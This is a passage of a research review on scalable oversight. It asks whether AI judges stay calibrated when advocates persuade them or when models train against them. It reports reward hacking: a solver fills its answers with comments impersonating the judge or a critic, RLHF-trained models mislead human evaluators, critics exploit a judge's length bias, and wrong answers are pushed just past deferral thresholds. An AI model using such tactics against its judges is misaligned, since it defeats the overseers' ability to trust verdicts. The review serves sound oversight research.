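The model was badly underconfident throughout. Its stated confidence averaged 28% when it was right 59% of the time, and 10% when it was right 44% of the time. The lower ECE for stated confidence therefore doesn't mean the model became better calibrated, and any sensible deferral rule would have sent nearly all its answers to a human.

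Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on questions from the same collection and found that the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.44 to 0.58. The two studies used different persuasive messages and different prompts for eliciting confidence, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Likelihood became less well calibrated in both studies. Tran also found that the four signals disagreed in other models, but the exact pattern was specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

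### Changed answers and inflated grades

Research on user rebuttals mostly measures how often a model gives in. Tran measured the effect of objecting separately from the effect of the answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. Asking it to answer again overturned 5 of those answers, saying "I think that's wrong" overturned 71, and simply stating a wrong answer overturned 77. When the user disputed a wrong answer and supplied the right one, the model corrected 65 of its 81 mistakes. It corrected only 12 when the user objected without offering an alternative.

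The model therefore tended to adopt whatever answer the user named, right or wrong. Other models varied widely in how easily they gave up right answers. When users disputed the answer and proposed a wrong one, Phi-4 gave up 8 right answers out of 200 trivia questions, and Llama-3-8B gave up 56.

A judge may be less exposed to this pressure than a model defending its own answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it as a follow-up than when they compared both answers side by side. Models were also easier to persuade when the rebuttal included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. These results concern agreement, not calibration, but they suggest that experiments with follow-up messages may overstate the effect on a judge in a debate, who sees both sides before answering. A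 judge in a consultancy gives a first opinion and then hears one advocate argue against it, which is much closer to the follow-up experiments.

Persuasive wording can also raise the grade a model gives to wrong work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models score mathematical solutions with deliberate errors from 0 to 5. The researchers added irrelevant sentences to the solutions, such as flattery or appeals to authority. All 14 models gave inflated scores in at least some conditions. The largest average increase on any set of problems was about 8%, and scores from the most robust model, GPT-4o, rose by up to 4.2%.

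In the detailed results for four of the models, the most effective of the seven persuasive techniques raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of model and problem set. The average increase was 3.55%, little more than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Without any persuasion, the same models already gave most sets of flawed solutions more than 3.4 points out of 5. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but leniency towards wrong work was probably a bigger problem than persuasion.

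Hwang and colleagues' results show biased scoring rather than overconfidence, because a grade is not a probability of being right. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) showed in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that attacks targeting a model's stated confidence can distort it and often change the model's answer as well.

### Judging a truth against a persuasive falsehood

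The experiment by Agarwal and Khanna is closer to oversight, because the model judges advocates' claims and rates its confidence. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that invite common misconceptions, using copies of the same model as advocates and judge. They varied the maximum length of the two answers from 30 to 300 words.

The confidence-weighted override rate, which counts confident mistakes more heavily, was lowest for most models when the word limit for answers was between 90 and 120. Shorter answers may give a judge too little information, and longer ones may give the advocate of the falsehood more room to persuade. Above 120 words, the results differed by model, with Mistral-7B making more confident mistakes again and Phi-4 staying fairly steady.

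Most of the models also had higher override rates on ordinary questions than on questions written to trick language models. So a judge that passes a test of known trick questions could still accept a persuasive falsehood on a question that looks straightforward.

The judges tended to state lower confidence when they chose the falsehood, so their confidence usually gave some indication of a mistake. For two of the models, confidence in wrong choices fell as the answers grew longer. Phi-4 was an exception, stating fairly high confidence even when it was wrong.

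These results show that judges make confident mistakes after reading persuasive falsehoods, but not how much of the problem the persuasion causes. The same judges were not also tested alone, and only the advocate of the falsehood was trying to persuade them.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied a form of debate in which no model has to defend an answer it disagrees with. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the judge sees only what the proposer wrote. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

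Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The table shows how much higher judges scored with debate than with consultancy. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked something themselves, such as by tracing the program on an example, instead of repeating what the advocates said.

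| Advocates and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Correct verdicts with independent checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
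| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection as evidence instead of checking it. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings and each met either both conditions or neither. A language model reviewed the transcripts to measure how often judges checked claims, and its ratings weren't compared with those of human reviewers.

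A critic helped a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better in consultancies. Simplifying the 35B judge's instructions also reduced the advantage, to 7.3 points. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

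The published error rates also show how argument changes the reliability of a verdict. Opus 4.5 judged 119 logic puzzles, 72 of which the proposer had solved, and its error rates imply the following results.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy | Solutions accepted | Acceptances that were right | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 63% | 66 | 71% | 53% |
| The solution and the proposer's defence | 70% | 102 | 68% | 82% |
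| A debate between proposer and critic | 81% | 93 | 76% | 96% |

Hearing only the proposer made the judge more accurate overall, but it accepted 33 wrong solutions instead of 19. Its rejections became much more reliable and its acceptances slightly less reliable, so to stay calibrated it would have to raise its confidence in rejections and lower its confidence in acceptances. After a debate, nearly all of its 26 rejections were correct, but about a quarter of its acceptances were still wrong. If only verdicts with at least a 90% chance of being right could take effect without review, a human would have to review most acceptances unless the judge's confidence could be used to identify the correct ones.

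Elasky and colleagues asked their judges for a confidence between 50% and 100% with each verdict, but they analyzed only the verdicts. In one transcript in the appendix, a gpt-oss-20B judge reported 99% confidence in a wrong verdict. The program under review was supposed to calculate the fewest grid points one must block to seal off a disc of a given radius. The proposer and the critic both accepted the same wrong formula, which gives 16 points for a radius of 4 when the correct number is 20. The critic objected only that the program didn't follow the formula. The judge confirmed that it did, and accepted the program.

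The paper attributes this error to the judge's failure to check what it calls a valid counterexample, a disc of radius zero. But the program in the full transcript handles that case correctly, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The judge's error was treating the formula as settled because both advocates agreed on it. When a critic shares the proposer's mistake, its failed objection can make a judge more confident for no good reason, because the judge may conclude that the solution has survived a real test.

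### Advocates who both expect to win

Language models are overconfident as advocates too. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy motions over three rounds. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to 100%, and an average above 50% across all debaters shows overconfidence regardless of who won.

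| Opponents | Average estimate after first speech | After last speech | Debates in which both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | None |

The debaters became more confident as they heard more opposition. In debates between different models, average overconfidence grew from 23 percentage points to 33. Even models told that they were debating an exact copy of themselves, and that their chance of winning was 50%, ended the debate estimating it at 57%.

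The timing of the estimates may explain part of the rise. Each debater gave its estimate just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so its newest evidence was always its own best case. Similarly one-sided evidence makes people overconfident. A calibrated debater would allow for the speech it had not seen. The instructions also described the estimates as bets and asked the models to think of them as amounts of money, so some of the numbers may reflect determination more than a considered probability.

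Human debaters also start out overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models'.

This is clear evidence that advocates are miscalibrated about their chances of winning, but it doesn't show that judges are miscalibrated about the truth. It matters for oversight because a judge may treat an advocate's confidence as evidence. If both sides usually claim more than a 75% chance of winning, the judge can learn almost nothing from those claims about which side is right. The same problem could arise if a developer saved money by having one model argue for an answer and then rate its own case.

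### Do newer models behave the same way?

The studies that directly measured calibration or win estimates used models well behind those of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Tran's main experiments used models with up to 14 billion, and Prasad and Nguyen's debaters included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025.

Results are mixed on whether more capable models resist persuasion better. In the experiments on code and logic, the more capable judges kept checking claims after a critic joined, and the weaker ones checked less. But Hwang and colleagues found that larger models were not much harder to influence with irrelevant persuasive sentences. Two other papers still treat persuadability as an open problem. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses adversarial pressure to measure how reliable model judges' verdicts are, and *Assessing and Explaining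 the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has two advocates argue legal questions before a model judge.

Carro and colleagues tested a more recent judge, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates. A gain in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge's most confident verdicts were reliable.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist in Elasky and colleagues' code release. It includes the cached outputs of their experiments, which used judges as recent as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Where those outputs include the judges' stated confidence, anyone could compare it with the correct answers, in consultancy and in debate, without running a new experiment.

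## Does a judge's reliability survive when a model is trained to win its approval?

A judge usually becomes less reliable when a model is trained to win its approval, unless something counteracts this. The judge itself may not change, but training changes the answers it sees, and the wrong ones become concentrated in cases where the judge is easiest to convince. In the most thorough experiment, adding a critic delayed this decline considerably. The experiment measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts but not its confidence in them.

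### How training finds a judge's errors

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so if the reward is a judge's approval, training also reinforces wrong answers that convince the judge.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions, 600 of them correctly. A judge reports 95% confidence in 600 of the answers, of which 570 are right. The other 30 all cite an impressive theorem that doesn't apply. Training rewards such citations until 300 of the model's 400 wrong answers contain one. The judge now reports 95% confidence in 870 answers, and only 66% of those are right. It reacts to each kind of answer as before, and the model is no worse at mathematics, but the judge is now overconfident by almost 30 percentage points.

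Choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts has a similar effect, but it is limited to tricks that already appear in the drafts, while training can make a rare trick common.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. If the judge's 30 mistakes had been random, the model could not have learned a habit that reproduced them. The review also warns that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how useful it will be in training.

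*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that check robots' behaviour, also concludes that a failure detector calibrated on one version of a robot's control system loses some of its statistical guarantee once the control system is trained against the detector.

### What a known threshold would reward

If verdicts below a confidence threshold go to a human, training may also reward a model for pushing the judge's confidence just past that threshold. This is an inference from the incentives, because the main training experiments didn't include deferral to a human.

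Suppose verdicts with at least 90% confidence take effect immediately, and a reviewer who never errs decides the rest. Right answers always earn the full reward. A wrong answer earns nothing if the judge is 89% confident in it and the full reward at 90%, and raising the judge's confidence to 99% earns nothing more. Wrong answers would therefore tend to collect just above the threshold, where verdicts would be correct less often than the judge's confidence implies. This could happen even if the model had no information about the threshold, because training would reinforce the wrong answers that cross it.

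Other reward schemes would move the errors elsewhere. If the reward rises steadily with the judge's confidence, wrong answers should cluster near the top of the scale. If the developer penalises the model for using reviewers' time, the model also gains by pushing right answers over the threshold. Reviewers' mistakes weaken the model's incentive to push wrong answers over it. If reviewers approve 40% of wrong answers, crossing the threshold raises a wrong answer's average reward from 0.4 to 1, instead of from 0 to 1.

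### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with automatic rewards standing in for human approval. One reward model imitated people's ratings of arguments about the passages, another imitated general preferences between chatbot answers, and programs earned a reward for passing two simple tests.

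People judged work the models produced before and after this training. The 35 people who judged answers had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
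| Questions, general preferences | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The question-answering models became better at inventing or selecting evidence. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

After the model was trained, evaluators also approved more wrong answers to questions with 100% confidence and more wrong programs with 75% confidence. These figures can't establish how well calibrated the evaluators were, because the payments encouraged them to exaggerate their confidence. For programs, a judgment made with 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, one made with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" paid $2. Someone who was guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming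 certainty, compared with $3 by claiming 75% confidence. But the payments were the same before and after training, so they don't explain the change.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people much less often when they were wrong. People who evaluated the programs became more confident and better calibrated.

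The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passages, so training could reward arguments only for sounding right.

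Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences as the reward, using full passages, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. The original results still show that a model trained to persuade can mislead people who have the passage in front of them, but they don't show how often normal training produces such a model.

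*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test about advising shoppers, the model made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

### Training with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues explain that a judge's false approvals are especially harmful in training because they teach the model that flawed reasoning works, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped their judges, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added, but the researchers didn't train any models.

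*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The training used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

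The judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes for "correct". In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes for "incorrect". Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress, but trained on them only in a separate comparison run.

The judge's performance was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it.

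| Source of reward | Solver's peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Held | Stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training. Holding accuracy steady may therefore matter more than the two-percentage-point gain at the peak.

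The solver's main tactic was to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was always typed first and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later or have been typed before lunch. The solution included remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean, and the judge approved it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

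With a critic, these impersonations did not become dominant, although the solver still used unjustified shortcuts. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. Slower training may explain part of the delay in the judge's decline, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. It doesn't easily explain why the solver also reached a higher peak.

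The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding the limit. This kept the game balanced, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably exploit the judge by default.

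They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its correlation with the truth then fell faster, even with a critic, which often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic slowed the decline, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critic.

A solver trained to win a judge's approval may exploit the judge at least as much on new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver on a fifth of the problems, its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

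### What the judge's votes could reveal

The correlation measures how well the judge classified answers, not whether it was calibrated. It doesn't show whether the judge approved wrong answers unanimously or by a narrow margin, which determines whether a deferral rule could have caught them.

The eight votes could help answer that question. Researchers could treat the share of votes for an answer as the judge's confidence that it is right. If the judge is well calibrated, answers with six votes should be right about 75% of the time, and nearly all those with eight should be right. Researchers could check this at several points in training, with and without the critic.

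The published results suggest that the judge became more overconfident without a critic. Apart from formatting penalties, the solver's average reward is the average share of votes in its favour, and this rose while fewer of its answers were right. If a judge were too strict at first, however, a rise in votes could initially improve its calibration.

The critic may also have made the judge less confident without changing its verdict. The critic's complaints about ambiguous wording sometimes swayed a few votes but rarely a majority. Under a deferral rule, such complaints could send correct answers to human reviewers unnecessarily.

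Eight votes give only a rough measure of confidence. A judge with a 75% chance of approving an answer on each vote will approve it on all eight 10% of the time.

### Does the critic need training too?

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a more worrying result. The solver's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues say a key difference is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their solver could already answer. Carro and colleagues call preventing this kind of exploitation an open challenge.

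A solver can improve even while its judge becomes less reliable, because training only requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones on average. Suppose spurious objections lower the judge's confidence from 90% to 50% for right answers and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. Training would still reward right answers, but the judge's confidence would no longer match how often answers are right, and a rule that sends answers below 90% confidence to a human would send all of them.

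In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic, and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of up to 20 solutions the judge scored highest. The score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct.

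Without a critic, choosing among more solutions to the programming problems raised the judge's average probability but lowered accuracy, which is close to a direct measurement of growing overconfidence. On the logic puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge isn't always harmful. Adding a critic for the programming and proof problems lowered the judge's probabilities and raised accuracy.

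Choosing the most damaging critiques added no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which an unchanging critic did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. One possible explanation is that a solver can learn to get past an unchanging critic over a long training run, just as it learns to get past an unchanging judge. Choosing among 20 solutions applies much less pressure and can't teach the solver a trick that works across many problems. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

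### Calibration measured during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured a judge's calibration on the answers a model produced while training against it. They adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept the judge fixed. After the model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on mathematics problems, its accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when it trained on the correct answers.

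Across 25,600 answers from the training run, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. A judge that used ordinary token probabilities, with the same underlying model and the same adjustment, had an error of 0.141. The gap between the first judge's probabilities and the truth stayed stable during training, with no sign that the model being trained had learned to exploit it.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it judged, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. Also, 100 steps may be too few for a small model to discover the judge's weaknesses. The researchers' company, FuturixAI, also built the judge.

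Calibration was worse on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the model only on 1,758 problems it had mostly failed before, the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were.

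## What keeps a judge calibrated under argument, and at what cost?

Besides adding an opposing advocate or pooling several judges' verdicts, developers can address poor calibration by training the judge, correcting its confidence afterwards, deferring doubtful cases under a statistical guarantee, or helping the people who make the final decision. Most remedies learn from cases with known answers, so they can fail when an advocate's arguments stop resembling those cases. The others need something that may be just as scarce, such as feedback on every decision or a second model that is honest.

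### Training the judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, wanted to use a judge's confidence as the reward for training debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was a poor choice of judge because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant defended the right answer only half the time. Even if it accepted every right answer, only 50 of every 72 answers it accepted would be right, so an average confidence above 69% in the accepted answers would be too high.

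They fine-tuned the model on people's verdicts from the story experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. On validation transcripts, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy. The training taught it to write its confidence as a number, but the probability it gave to each debater's name was better calibrated than that number.

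When a small model was then trained to win debates before this judge, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training models as consultants brought no such gain. The calibration results, however, come from the validation transcripts, not from arguments by advocates trained against the judge. A judge that learns from human verdicts may also learn human errors, including the overconfidence people showed in consultancies.

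Arnesen and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no further training. They ran two separate consultancies on each question, one arguing for each answer, and averaged the judge's probabilities. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing the case for A, and answer B an 80% chance after hearing the case for B. The average is 50% for each, as it should be when the two cases are equally persuasive. Averaging cancels a judge's general tendency to agree with the consultant, but it doesn't help when the false answer is easier to argue for.

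Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and estimates its confidence with a trained probe. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained such probes with the Brier score as the loss. A probe needs about a tenth of the computation of repeated sampling. The table compares expected calibration error (ECE) for three of their judges on two benchmarks not used to train the probes.

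| Judge | JudgeBench (harder), stated confidence → probe | RewardBench (easier), stated confidence → probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.145 → 0.077 | 0.045 → 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 → 0.059 | 0.027 → 0.106 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.263 → 0.135 | 0.007 → 0.190 |

The probes improved calibration on the harder benchmark but worsened it on RewardBench, the easier one. Judges tend to be highly confident, and on RewardBench they were usually right, so their confidence matched their accuracy while the probes' estimates were too low. A system that used the probes to decide which verdicts to defer would send many correct ones to reviewers.

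Those benchmarks contain no advocate trying to persuade the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that persuasive messages made small models overconfident, and they built a probe called MTCal for conversations that include persuasion. It uses the conversation so far and is trained to reduce calibration error at every turn. They report that it made the models' confidence more reliable. However, their persuasive messages came from a set of known strategies, and an advocate that learned to fool the probe would be a harder test.

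### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Recalibration leaves the judge alone and converts its stated confidence into a more accurate number. Temperature scaling does this with a single parameter, T:

corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. If T is 2, the corrected odds are the square root of the original odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%.

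After hearing the advocate, the example judge from the measurement tables was right on 60% of its verdicts at 60% confidence and 65% of those at 90%. The best-fitting T, about 3.5, correctly lowers 90% to 65% but also lowers 60% to 53%, which is too low. Isotonic regression can fit both levels because it requires only that the corrected confidence never fall as the original rises. If accuracy falls as confidence rises, the method merges the levels. For example, if verdicts at 70% confidence are right 60% of the time and an equal number at 80% are right 56% of the time, both levels become 58%. Isotonic regression's flexibility makes it more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

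Neither method would have helped if fitted before the argument, because the judge was already calibrated then and the correction would have left its 90% confidence unchanged. Recalibration also can't restore lost discrimination. After correction, the example judge reports only 60% or 65% confidence, so a rule that sends cases below 90% to a human would send all of them.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one kind of task works on another, using 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. The table gives their main results, which cover 448 transfers between domains for eight small judges. A transfer counts as harmful if the correction worsened the judge's Brier score. Platt scaling is like temperature scaling with a second parameter that shifts all the log-odds up or down.

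| Correction | ECE in the new domain | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one other domain | 0.28 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other domain | 0.37 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on one other domain | 0.35 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all the other domains | 0.27 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 cases from the new domain | 0.25 | 9% |

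The simplest correction transferred best, and using 16 labelled cases from the new domain worked better than using any number from other domains. The judges were still badly calibrated. With only 24 test cases per transfer, chance would inflate these expected calibration errors, but it is unlikely to explain errors this large.

Calibration corrections fitted on another domain worked less well for stronger judges, which already needed less correction. Platt scaling transferred this way was harmful in 55% of transfers for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse on average. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 cases from the new domain improved the average Brier score in both groups.

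Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions. Afrin and Shihab decided before testing to accept any answer with a score of at least 50%. Platt scaling fitted on other domains pushed many scores below that threshold, which cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision cost. Anyone who recalibrates a judge therefore has to check the deferral threshold too.

Agnihotri and Kapoor built a judge whose calibration correction transferred better. They fitted the correction on mathematics answers and applied it to four other domains, and the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all four. The same procedure made calibration worse in all four for a judge that used ordinary token probabilities. But Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was still unreliable in some domains before correction, since answers it scored above 90% were right 94% of the time on general knowledge,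 76% on graduate-level science and 74% on code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge reading code without running it can't see the unusual inputs on which the code fails. Using about 100 labelled code answers reduced the ECE on code from 0.14 to 0.09.

No method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labelled cases or an assumption about how the domains are related. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, a judge gives every answer the same score. In one possible domain a quarter of the answers are right, and in another three quarters are. Without labels the two domains look identical, so any correction produces the same number for both and is at least 25 percentage points off in at least one of them.

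Their experiments involved no adversary, but an advocate could create the same problem by making false answers more convincing while the judge's scores stay the same. Repairing the calibration with sixteen labels would take little work if somebody could establish the right answers. The developer would have to notice the change and repeat the repair each time the advocate found a new tactic.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

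The cost-based deferral rule assumes that the judge's confidence is calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, avoid that assumption by choosing the threshold from labelled cases with a margin for bad luck. The user sets α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable chance that the procedure misses this target. The procedure then aims for

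P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements among the labelled cases above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and 100 labelled cases lie above a threshold. With five disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With eight, the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is only 8%.

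The guarantee holds even for a poorly calibrated judge, but a judge with poor discrimination will keep few cases. To get a better confidence signal, Jung and colleagues showed the model example preferences from one real or imaginary annotator at a time, then averaged its predictions across up to five annotators. On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. They also arranged judges in a cascade, where a cheap model passes its low-confidence cases to a stronger one and the strongest passes its own out of the cascade.

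They repeated the test 1,000 times on summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and a different random set of 500 labelled cases each time.

| Method | Cases kept | Tests that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, keeping verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, threshold with no margin for bad luck | 58% | 48% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 56% | 91% |

The margin cost little coverage here. The larger cost is that 44% of the cases still need a decision from someone else.

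The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source. In one test where the answers to be judged came from different models than the labelled ones, the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. But those answers weren't written to exploit the judge. An advocate that does exploit the judge could break the guarantee, as it could for any fitted threshold.

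The procedure also guarantees only that the judge agrees with people, who can be wrong. If an argument misleads both the judge and the people who label the cases, their shared mistake counts as a success.

### Adjusting caution as results come in

A system can respond to a changing adversary if it learns the outcome of each decision. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, studied an AI agent that proposes several possible actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Weaker models score each action, and the system penalises actions whose scores differ from the fallback's. It chooses the action with the highest value of

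usefulness − λ × penalty

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each decision, the system updates it:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after an unacceptable outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of unacceptable outcomes, and η sets the step size. With a 10% target and η at 0.3, an unacceptable outcome raises λ by 0.27 and an acceptable one lowers it by 0.03. Nine acceptable outcomes therefore offset one unacceptable outcome, which keeps the long-run rate of unacceptable outcomes near 10%.

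This is a conformal method, one of a family of techniques that control error rates without assuming a particular distribution of cases. Overman and Bayati tested it on 300 software tasks and in a text-based game.

| Setting | Rule | Unacceptable outcomes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% of tasks solved |
| Software | Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% of tasks solved |
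| Software | Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% of tasks solved |
| Game | No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 points |
| Game | Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 points |
| Game | Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 points |

The method came close to its target in both settings. It gave up about a quarter of the agent's advantage over the fallback in the game and about four fifths on the software tasks, although some of the lost software solutions were unacceptable.

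The guarantee covers any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary. Partway through a test, the researchers raised the chance that the agent's most thorough option was unacceptable from 20% to 80%, and the method stayed within about two points of its target. The guarantee also holds when the overseers' scores are uninformative, but λ then rises until the system nearly always chooses the fallback, which is safe but not very useful.

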